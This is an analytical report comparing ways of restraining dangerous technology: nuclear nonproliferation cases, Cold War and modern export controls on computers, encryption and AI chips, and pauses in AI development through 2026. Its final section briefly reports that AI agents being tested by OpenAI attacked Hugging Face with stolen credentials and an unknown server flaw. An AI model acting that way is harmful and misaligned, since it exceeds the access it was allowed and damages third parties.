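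The bombs had lost much of their purpose by then. Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Soviet Union was in decline, so the government no longer feared a Soviet-backed invasion. De Klerk also wanted to end the country's isolation, and he may not have wanted to leave nuclear weapons to the majority government that would follow apartheid. Foreign sanctions probably contributed, but they were mainly a response to apartheid, and nobody forced him to disarm.

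Verification was difficult even though South Africa's government cooperated, because officials had shredded the weapons programme's papers before the announcement. IAEA inspectors used the enrichment plant's operating records to estimate how much uranium it had made, and compared the estimate with the amount South Africa declared. They eventually found no sign that any was missing. No other state has given up an entire arsenal it built itself, although Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up Soviet warheads left on their territory.

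### Pressure from a protector

South Korea and Taiwan depended on the United States for their defence, and both began secret work on nuclear weapons. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, started in the early 1970s, after President Nixon withdrew 20,000 American troops. He tried to buy a French plant for separating plutonium from used reactor fuel. American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and loans for power reactors, and South Korea cancelled it in January 1976. Some research continued until about the time of Park's assassination in 1979. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had separated a tiny amount of plutonium in 1982 and enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000.

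Taiwan started its nuclear weapons program after China's first nuclear test in 1964. It bought a research reactor from Canada and worked on extracting plutonium. In 1976 it promised Washington that it would stop, but its scientists resumed in secret in the 1980s. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior nuclear official who was also a CIA informant, fled to the United States. Washington then made Taiwan close the reactor.

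In a 2015 article, the political scientist Gene Gerzhoy argues that the United States used what he calls alliance coercion on West Germany, threatening to withdraw the protection the country relied on. Such a threat works if the ally has no other protector and believes its current one might leave. Carrying it out would probably backfire, because an abandoned ally has more reason to want a bomb.

Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that the threat of sanctions has deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible by passing laws that cut off aid to states seeking the bomb. Since then, sanctions have rarely stopped a programme already under way. Successful deterrence is hard to see because a deterred state never faces sanctions. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20 states want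 a bomb and fear of sanctions deters 15 of them. The other five go ahead, and sanctions stop one. Anyone who studied only the five sanctioned states would find a 20% success rate, though sanctions and the fear of them had kept 16 of the 20 from getting a bomb.

The timing of weapons programmes fits this argument. Nearly a dozen states began one between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a Brown University profile. *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (Miller, 2014) also finds that states dependent on the United States became less likely to seek a bomb once the sanctions policy existed. Miller uses Taiwan to show that a threat of sanctions can also stop an existing programme, if the state is dependent on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

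But a state that depends on American trade and aid often has American protection too, so it has less need for a bomb. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) therefore classifies states by the threats they face and the protection they receive. NPT membership also grew during the same years. Sanctions probably caused some of the decline, but it is hard to say how much.

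Protectors also have other interests, which can take priority over preventing proliferation. The United States cut aid to Pakistan in 1979 because of its enrichment programme, then restored it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when it needed Pakistan's help. Pakistan went on to build a bomb. Miller (2019) advises governments to put nuclear restraint ahead of other disputes and to lift sanctions promptly when a state agrees to a deal. A state has little reason to give up its nuclear programme if it expects sanctions to continue anyway.

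### Did bombing Osirak delay Iraq?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad, because Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium. *The Begin Doctrine*, published by the Israeli research institute INSS, argues that this attack and a later one on a Syrian reactor postponed both countries' programmes much longer than technical delays would have.

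In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq*, Reiter doubts that the attack on Osiraq delayed Iraq's nuclear program much, partly because the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium. According to a commentary published by USC Dornsife, France had also pledged to shut the reactor down if it detected weapons work.

Using new Iraqi sources, including interviews with scientists, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) found in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq had no real weapons programme before the attack on Osirak, and that the attack triggered a secret one. The attack also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower route, because it had to try enriching uranium instead of making plutonium in a reactor. The programme was grossly inefficient, but a decade later Iraq was close to having a bomb.

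The State Department's intelligence branch concluded in a classified assessment that the attack had temporarily set back Iraq's research but might have done more harm than good (The Independent, 2021). It correctly predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors.

Whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done otherwise. If he was about to order a weapons programme anyway, perhaps because of his war with Iran, losing the reactor delayed it. If he would have let nuclear work continue without ordering a weapon, the attack may have brought a bomb closer. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence makes the second case more likely, though interviews cannot establish what Saddam would have decided.

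Syria is a better example for those who favour force. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor in 2007, and Syria is not known to have built another. The Syrian civil war, which began in 2011, would have made rebuilding difficult anyway.

### Disarming Iraq after 1991

Iraq's secret programme ended because of a war that began for another reason. After an American-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in early 1991, the UN Security Council made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Inspectors, who had previously checked only the sites that Iraq declared, could now go anywhere. They found a huge undeclared enrichment effort that used electromagnetic machines like those of the Manhattan Project. The IAEA had missed it while inspecting a declared site nearby.

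Iraqi officials hid equipment and documents, and soldiers once fired warning shots to keep inspectors away from a convoy, but the inspectors had removed all known weapons-usable material by early 1994. A year later Saddam's son-in-law defected, and Iraq admitted that in 1990 it had begun a rushed attempt to make a bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection. In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to sites the country has not declared.

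The inspectors left Iraq in 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. They had found no revived nuclear programme by March 2003, when the United States invaded to remove weapons that Iraq no longer had. American investigators later concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991, and Farley, in *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear*, credits that year's war with ending it.

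Containment of Iraq between 1991 and 2003 was more successful than Braut-Hegghammer suggests in a commentary on a possible attack on Iran. She writes that air strikes did little, containment crumbled and regime change proved disastrous. Support for the sanctions was fading, but Iraq never restarted its nuclear programme. Disarmament had worked, but other governments failed to recognise this, partly because Saddam kept obstructing inspectors. The sanctions also impoverished ordinary Iraqis, and the 2003 war killed well over 100,000 people.

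### Stuxnet and the 2015 agreement

Iran joined the NPT at the start but hid an enrichment programme until opponents of the government exposed it in 2002. American intelligence agencies and the IAEA believe that Iran stopped working on a warhead in 2003. It kept enriching uranium, which it says is for peaceful use.

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that journalists have traced to the United States and Israel. It infected the controllers at Iran's Natanz plant and changed the speed of the centrifuges until some broke, while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated that it destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges. American officials told the *New York Times* that it had set Iran back by 18 months to two years. Other experts thought the delay was slight, because Iran replaced the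 machines within months and produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than the year before. The production figures support their view, though Iran might have expanded faster without the attack.

Iran accepted much tighter limits in July 2015, in an agreement with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. It shipped nearly all its enriched uranium abroad, cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and promised not to enrich uranium above 3.67% for fifteen years. In return, the other parties lifted sanctions. American officials estimated that Iran would need about a year to produce enough uranium for one bomb, up from two or three months. Critics objected that the limits would expire, some after ten years.

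President Trump withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran complied. The agreement had held for about three and a half years when Iran started to exceed the limits, about a year after the withdrawal. Iran reached 60% enrichment in 2021.

### The strikes of June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killed more than a dozen leading nuclear scientists. The United States joined on 21 June, using its largest conventional bomb on Fordow, an enrichment plant deep underground. Neither government presented intelligence that Iran had decided to build a weapon. Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" the programme, but official estimates of the damage varied widely.

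| Who made the estimate | When | Effect of the strikes |
|---|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked | June 2025 | Programme set back a few months |
| Rafael Grossi, head of the IAEA | June 2025 | Iran could resume enrichment in a matter of months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission | June 2025 | Ability to build weapons set back many years |
| Pentagon | July 2025 | Programme set back one to two years |
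| US intelligence, from anonymous sources | May 2026 | Time needed to build a bomb up from 3–6 months to 9–12 months |

The estimates disagree partly because they measure different things. Iran could start enriching on a small scale long before it had rebuilt three large plants. Politics may also have influenced the public estimates. Ynet's *Attacks on Iran set back nuclear program by a year or two* notes that, according to CNN, Israeli officials actually estimated a delay of only two years. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* attributes the gap between American and Israeli assessments to differences in doctrine, assumptions and tolerance for risk.

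The figures in the last row come from The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say*. They imply that the strikes added about six months to the time Iran would need. This estimate could be too low, because it is hard to know how much expertise Iran lost when Israel killed its scientists.

The strikes also ended most inspections. The IAEA had been visiting Iranian sites almost daily, but an Iranian law that took effect on 1 July 2025 barred cooperation until Iran received assurances about the safety of its facilities and scientists. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran had declared a further enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the attack began that day and prevented the visit. The IAEA still does not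 know exactly where the plant is.

### Iran in late 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. They mainly struck conventional forces, so American intelligence agencies did not change their estimate of how long Iran would need to build a bomb. A truce in April and a memorandum in June did not settle the conflict. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that the June deal soon unravelled over the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for oil tankers. By July the United States and Iran were exchanging strikes again, and American analysts thought the strikes were unlikely to soften Iran's negotiating position, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intelligence Says Military Action Unlikely to Change Iran’s Negotiating Position* (2026).

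In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. As of mid-November, inspectors could not locate Iran's 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium (The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*). At 60% enrichment, the uranium contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The IAEA counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as enough for one bomb, so the missing material could supply about ten bombs after further enrichment. Inspectors have recently visited the Bushehr power station but none of the bombed sites.

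The IAEA believes some of the uranium is in tunnels at Isfahan, and it has seen regular vehicle traffic at the entrance. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) suggests Iran may be moving material towards the uninspected enrichment plant. Trump said on 12 November that the United States did not need a deal. Qatar was still trying to revive the talks on 1 December.

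### Delay and its side effects

The 2015 agreement and the 2025 strikes lengthened Iran's path to a bomb by similar amounts. The agreement added about nine months to the time Iran needed to make the uranium for a bomb, and the strikes added about six months to the time it needed to make the whole weapon. But under the agreement, Iran had sent its stockpile abroad and inspectors could have reported any cheating. After the strikes, the stockpile was missing and the inspectors were gone. If the United States had stayed in the agreement and Iran had continued to comply, the limit on enrichment would have applied until about 2031.

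These figures all measure how fast Iran could build a bomb once it decided to, not how much the strikes delayed one. If Iran did not intend to build a bomb, the strikes delayed nothing. They may also have made Iran more likely to decide to build one. Nobody outside Iran can tell whether they did, and the loss of inspections makes it harder to find out.

Force works best against a state that cannot replace what it loses. Iraq and Syria relied on foreign help for their reactors, while Iran makes its own centrifuges and has thousands of trained people. Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief, similarly concludes that attacks may halt a programme temporarily, but that a state with advanced capabilities may respond by intensifying its efforts, possibly underground. Proposals to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage raise the same question of how quickly the target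 could rebuild.

Pressure on South Korea and Taiwan brought a much longer delay than any of the attacks, with much smaller drawbacks. Neither has a nuclear weapon about half a century after the United States first intervened. This pressure committed the United States to defending South Korea indefinitely, though the United States would probably have made that commitment anyway. It could not have worked on Iran, which had no American protection to lose. Iraq's disarmament shows that outsiders can also stop a determined enemy, but it took a military defeat, years of sanctions and a level of access for inspectors that no undefeated state has accepted.

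### Rating

| Restraint | Coverage | Duration | Leakage | Counterfactual delay | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT and its inspections | Nearly every state, but not India, Israel or Pakistan | Since 1970 | Secret programmes in Iraq, Libya and North Korea, among others | Probably decades for some states | Moderate |
| South Africa's disarmament | One state | Since about 1991 | None known | Lasting so far | Moderate |
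| American pressure on South Korea and Taiwan | Two dependent allies | Since the 1970s | Taiwan resumed work in the 1980s, small South Korean experiments | Probably decades | Moderate |
| Bombing of Osirak, 1981 | One reactor | Iraq never rebuilt it | A larger secret programme | Disputed, possibly negative | Weak |
| Disarmament of Iraq, from 1991 | One state | Until the 2003 invasion | Hidden papers and parts, but no revived programme | At least twelve years | Moderate |
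| Stuxnet | One plant | Months | Iran expanded enrichment | Disputed, from almost none to two years | Weak |
| 2015 agreement with Iran | One state | About three and a half years | No significant breach found before the US withdrawal | Not shown, though a bomb would have taken longer | Weak |
| Strikes on Iran, 2025–26 | Known plants, but not the uranium | Since June 2025 | Unknown without inspectors | Disputed, from months to many years | Weak so far |

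The 2015 agreement rates as weak only because nobody can show that Iran would otherwise have built a bomb. It did better on leakage than the strikes did, and might have rated higher if it had lasted.

The NPT's effect is the hardest to judge, because many of its members would have gone without nuclear weapons anyway. It probably helped most with states that wanted a bomb mainly in case their neighbours got one. Argentina and Brazil, for instance, opened their nuclear plants to each other's inspectors in the early 1990s, but joined the treaty only later that decade, so even in their case the treaty does not fully explain their restraint.

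## Export controls on computers, encryption and AI chips

Iraq and Syria could not easily replace their bombed reactors because they had relied on foreign suppliers. Governments can exploit this dependence without force by blocking exports. The Western allies did this with computers and machine tools during the Cold War, and since October 2022 the United States has done it with the chips that Chinese companies need to train AI models.

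An export control starts with a list of goods, usually defined by a technical measure such as speed. A company that wants to sell a listed item to certain countries must apply for a licence, which the government can refuse or grant with conditions. The company also does much of the enforcing because it knows the product and the customer, but it loses money on every sale it turns down. The targeted country can respond by smuggling the goods, buying something similar that is not on the list, or learning to make its own.

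Controls work best at a bottleneck, where only a few companies make something essential and nobody else can soon copy it. They also work better on products than on knowledge. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman 1979) points out that selling a machine does not usually teach the buyer how to make another.

### CoCom

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949 to restrict sales to the Soviet bloc. Its members eventually included Japan and every NATO country except Iceland. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel, 1989) describes CoCom as an informal body with no founding treaty, about a dozen staff and a budget of roughly $500,000 a year. It kept three lists, covering nuclear items, munitions, and industrial goods with military uses. A member government needed the consent of every other member to sell the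 more sensitive industrial goods to the Soviet bloc. Each country enforced the rules through its own customs service and police, and CoCom could not punish a member that ignored the rules.

In 1976 an American company, Cyril Bath, applied to sell ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused at first but changed its mind because France was already selling similar machines there. CoCom still blocked the American sale, because France had never asked for permission for its own sales and would not admit to them. Cyril Bath lost the order even though it had followed the rules, and the Soviet Union still got its presses.

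*Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 report by the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, judged CoCom "reasonably effective, albeit imperfect". Many CoCom members thought its control list was too long to enforce. A single member could keep an item on the list, so others stopped taking some of the restrictions seriously. The report judged sales through countries outside CoCom to be the weakest point.

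### Theft, diversion and quieter submarines

Soviet agencies listed the Western technology they wanted. Between 1976 and 1980 they met more than 3,500 specific requests for equipment and documents, according to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991). The Soviets estimated that about 70% of what they acquired was under export controls. Spies obtained some of it, but a more common method was diversion, in which a buyer in a third country imported a machine legally and resold it to the Soviet bloc. Some third countries had little money for enforcement, and others did not share the West's fear of the Soviet Union.

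The best-known illegal sale came after John Walker, who sold US Navy secrets to Moscow, revealed that American forces could track Soviet submarines by the noise of their propellers. To make quieter propellers, the Soviets needed more precise milling machines. In April 1981 they ordered four from Toshiba Machine of Japan for $17.4 million, each able to shape a propeller nine metres across. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*, Japanese officials were told the machines were a simpler model for a civilian electricity project. The Norwegian arms maker Kongsberg supplied the computer controls. Two of the machines were in place in Leningrad by the end of 1983.

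A senior American official claimed that the sale had made Soviet submarines at least ten times quieter (Los Angeles Times' *Norwegian Calls Soviet Arms Bid ‘a Good Deal’*). The claim is hard to check, and Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. Toshiba had a motive for saying that the Soviets already had similar French equipment, but Norwegian police found that French, British, Italian and West German firms had sold the Soviet Union 140 advanced milling machines with Kongsberg controls over ten years (Los Angeles Times' *Illegal Sales to Soviets Probed by Norway*). Toshiba had refused a Soviet order in the mid-1970s and then watched a rival in frustration, according to Time's *Beware of Machines in Disguise*.

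### Why Soviet computers fell behind

The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three to five years in memory chips, four to six in microprocessors and more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. It dated products by their first delivery, which understated the American lead. Companies outside the communist world shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet factories made between a hundredth and a thousandth as many. Despite its huge acquisition effort, the Soviet Union was still at least five to ten years behind in most key technologies in 1990.

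The CIA blamed the Soviet lag first on central planning, then on secrecy between institutes, production quotas that rewarded quantity over quality, and officials' fear that computers would loosen their control of information. Export controls were not among its main reasons. Goodman's history supports this. Soviet engineers had a working stored-program computer in 1951, two years after the first British one. They then fell behind largely because Soviet leaders saw little use for computers beyond scientific calculation. IBM built more than 14,000 machines of one series between 1960 and 1963, while Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of their most important model and its successor in about fifteen years.

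In the late 1960s the Soviet bloc switched to copying IBM's System/360. The West could not effectively withhold the software because thousands of customers around the world already had it. But adapting it to Soviet-bloc machines took as long as IBM had taken to develop it. Users then got little help. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran its computer for three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen, in a room without air conditioning.

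One sale that did go ahead suggests that freer trade might have achieved little. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a complete factory in Yerevan, in Soviet Armenia, for making a type of computer memory. It could produce 120 million bits a year, but in its first eighteen months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5% of its capacity. The equipment worked, but the quality of the Soviet metals was too low.

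The controls probably had more effect on the largest computers. Americans delivered their first commercial supercomputer in 1976, and the CIA expected no Soviet equivalent before 1985. Time reported that the US government refused to let the Soviets buy advanced machines, including one priced at $13 million. But supercomputers were among the hardest machines to build, so Soviet ones might have arrived late even without controls. CoCom was older than the commercial computer industry, so there is no earlier period without controls to use as a comparison.

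*Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* (Marks 2023) argues that export controls played a critical role in the West's victory in the Cold War. IATP's *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* disagrees, arguing that licensing came to cover some 40% of American industrial exports while trying to stop the spread of technology became increasingly futile. Central planning explains most of the Soviet lag in computing. Export controls probably lengthened that lag for the most powerful machines, and they forced the Soviet Union to spend money and skilled labour on getting round them. CoCom's members dissolved it in March 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

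### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. The United States classed strong encryption as a munition because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. From 1992, companies could easily export mass-market software only if its encryption keys were 40 bits or shorter.

Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible values. In 1995 a French student broke one in eight days by trying possible values on computers at several institutions. Software sold inside the United States could use 128-bit keys, which have 2⁸⁸ times as many possible values, far too many for anyone to try.

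Strong encryption had already left the country by then. In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and dropped the case in 1996. His supporters then exported a later version as printed books of code, which was legal, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages. By 1999 companies in 35 other countries were making some 800 encryption products. American software firms complained that the controls were losing them customers without stopping the spread of encryption, and in January 2000 the government allowed exports of most retail encryption products, regardless of strength, after a single review.

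The restrictions delayed strong encryption for ordinary people abroad, whose web browsers came with short, weak keys. But foreign governments and skilled criminals, who worried the intelligence agencies most, could get stronger tools elsewhere. The weak keys also outlasted the policy, and in 2015 researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites, including ones Americans visited, into using them.

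### The rules on AI chips

A program can be copied for almost nothing, but a modern AI chip needs one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading chips. TSMC makes them in Taiwan and prints their finest patterns with machines that only ASML, a Dutch company, knows how to build. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell these machines to China.

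On 7 October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell its most powerful AI chips to China, and normally refused them. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and barred Americans from helping advanced Chinese chip factories without permission. It also applied to many foreign-made chips, because their makers use American technology. Japan and the Netherlands added their own limits on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

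The rules measure a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is how many trillion operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 990 × 16, or about 15,800. The 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more that could also exchange data with other chips above a certain speed. Nvidia slowed down the connection and kept selling almost the same chips to China. The United States extended the rule to cover those chips in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates more slowly but has fast memory and is well suited to running trained models. The United States blocked sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and agreed to allow them again in July.

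In December 2025 President Trump went further and agreed to sales of the H200, a chip now two generations behind Nvidia's best. Under the rule of January 2026, officials judge applications case by case. Exports to China may not exceed half of what the company ships to American customers. A laboratory in the United States must test the chips, which are subject to a 25% tariff on the way (Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026)). By May the government had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for China, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* reports that 150,000 of these were for Tencent, which the Pentagon had already listed as linked to China's military.

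Few of these chips reached China, because the Chinese government had begun restricting imports to help its own chipmakers. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible in July. Nvidia did sell $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended in October, but about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s, without giving a reason.

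### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent computing power from data centres in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the American licences, had advised that its rules did not cover this, because the data centre ships nothing to the customer (WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026)).

Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that will give a company based in China or any of 21 other countries access to more than 12 million TPP. They also need one for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US government sees a high risk of diversion. The rule also formally repealed the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system of January 2025, which no one had enforced. Jones Day's *United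 States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence.

Twelve million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H200s, which is a strict limit for training. At 40% of their top speed, 750 of these chips would take more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold at which a Californian law treats a model as a frontier model. The limit is looser for running models, since a company could apparently rent 700 chips at each of several unconnected data centres. American officials may also disagree about the policy. BIS (2026) took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing unnamed sources, that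 the head of BIS had been pressing his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

### Smuggling, Chinese chips and computing power

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. As in Cold War diversion, front companies in third countries buy servers and send them on. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, also obtained a large number of chips from TSMC through an intermediary, which helps explain why the new rule makes chip factories check their customers more carefully.

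China's own output is growing, but from a low base. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg later reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading model in 2026. Without ASML's best machines, Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. The number of H200s held in Hong Kong roughly matched Huawei's planned output of its leading model for all of 2026, and each H200 was more powerful than the Huawei chip.

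Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Its data covered only 10–20% of that computing power worldwide, and Chinese owners have become more secretive, so China's true share could be higher. American companies spend far more on data centres than Chinese companies do, so the controls cannot account for the whole difference.

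### How far Chinese models trail

In January 2026 Epoch AI calculated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had estimated the gap at three to six months. Both figures predate the H200 sales and the latest models.

Nobody knows how large this gap would have been without the controls, so its small size doesn't prove that they have failed, as some people claim, and its persistence doesn't prove that they work, as others claim. Suppose, with invented figures, that the leader's training compute grows fourfold a year and that better methods, which both countries learn, make each unit of compute three times as useful each year. The leader's effective compute then grows twelvefold a year. A rival that always has a tenth of the leader's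 compute will trail by log 10 ÷ log 12 years, or about eleven months. With half the leader's compute, it would trail by about three months. If the controls reduced the rival's share from half to a tenth, they added about eight months to the gap, but an outsider could observe only the eleven-month total.

The real gap also depends on things that chip controls do not affect. Chinese developers can read published research and train their models on the output of American models, as American companies accuse them of doing. They also bought many chips before the rules tightened. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models surprised American competitors in early 2025, trained one of them on about 2,000 of the slowed-down chips that Nvidia had sold legally. A chip shortage also has effects that comparing the best models does not show, such as fewer experiments and less capacity to serve customers. DeepSeek's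 founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money, which is good evidence that the controls slowed at least one capable developer.

### A slower rival or a self-sufficient one?

Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China helps their Chinese competitors. His reasoning is sound, though his company had an interest in the sales. Before 2022, Chinese internet companies preferred Nvidia's chips, and Huawei struggled to sell to them. By cutting off Nvidia, the United States gave Huawei customers it might not have won for years. More orders help a chipmaker find and fix production faults faster, and the CIA saw low production volume as one reason Soviet chipmaking stayed behind.

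Supporters of the controls reply that China wanted to make its own chips anyway. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, long before the AI restrictions, and in 2026 it turned away American chips it could have bought. On this view, selling chips to China adds to its computing power now without making it less determined to replace them with its own. The limits on chipmaking equipment also slow that effort. CoCom could do this less reliably when several countries sold similar machine tools.

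The two sides can both be right at different times. Suppose, again with invented figures, that without controls China would import 100 units of computing power a year and make 10 itself in the first year, with its output growing by 20% a year after that. With controls, it imports nothing, but its output grows by 60% a year. It then gains less computing power in each of the first six years than it would have without controls, and more from the seventh. Its cumulative total catches up in the ninth year. Whether the controls are worthwhile depends on whether the most dangerous developments in AI come before or after that point. If equipment limits hold that growth to 30% a year, China's annual supply does not catch up until the twelfth year.

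So far the controls seem to have slowed China rather than made it self-sufficient, since Chinese companies still wanted the H200 four years after the first rule. Beijing's decision to hold those chips at the border suggests that it expects this to change. The controls have also prompted retaliation. In October 2025 China announced broad limits on rare earths, metals whose processing it dominates worldwide, and the United States then suspended for a year its rule extending the controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted firms. After the November 2026 rule, China promised countermeasures without specifying them (The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026)).

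### Rating

For export controls, coverage means the share of capable suppliers that the rules bind.

| Restraint | Coverage | Duration | Leakage | Counterfactual delay | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom, 1949–94 | Most Western suppliers, but not neutral countries or newer Asian producers | Over four decades | Heavy theft and diversion | Probably years for the largest computers, little shown for the rest | Moderate for large computers, weak for others |
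| US encryption controls, to 2000 | One country, with suppliers in 35 others | Most limits gone by 2000 | Strong software abroad from 1991 | Some years for ordinary users, little for the intended targets | Weak |
| US controls on AI chips, from 2022 | Nearly all makers of the best chips and tools outside China | Since October 2022, with reversals | Smuggling, redesigned chips and rented computing | Real for China's computing power, unmeasured for its models | Moderate for computing power, weak so far for models |

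The rating for AI chips could change in either direction. The rule on rented computing closes a large gap if BIS enforces it. But if Huawei can match Nvidia's older chips in quantity within a few years, the controls will have caused a short delay and created a competitor that the US cannot restrict through export licences.

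## Pauses and delays in AI development, 2019–2026

AI companies have sometimes delayed releasing their own models. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. Over the next nine months it published larger and larger versions while looking for signs of misuse. It found no strong evidence of misuse and released the full model that November. By then, two recent graduates had published a replica. Critics still cite GPT-2 as a false alarm. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), for example, calls the model "quaint, not dangerous".

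In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter asking every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading laboratory announced a pause. Elon Musk signed the letter, then launched his own AI company, xAI, that July. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argues that the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so researchers could not have used the extra time to study those dangers.

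In 2023, Anthropic promised that if its models' abilities outran its safety measures, it would pause training or delay release until the measures caught up. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. According to Firstpost, the company said it did so because governments had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the promise if competitors did not make similar ones. Without the commitment, the timing and length of any later pause depended on its managers' judgement.

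### Companies that held back alone

Anthropic at first offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected organisations. According to the newsletter Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Outsiders cannot check the size of that lead, but METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated an early version in March, so the model existed well before June. Anthropic limited customers' access but kept developing new models in the meantime.

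The pauses of summer 2026 followed break-ins by AI models. In July OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its agents, AI models that carry out long tasks on their own, when a swarm of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in its servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good results, for two weeks, including the training that prepares its latest models for release. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Six days later it began to release GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far.

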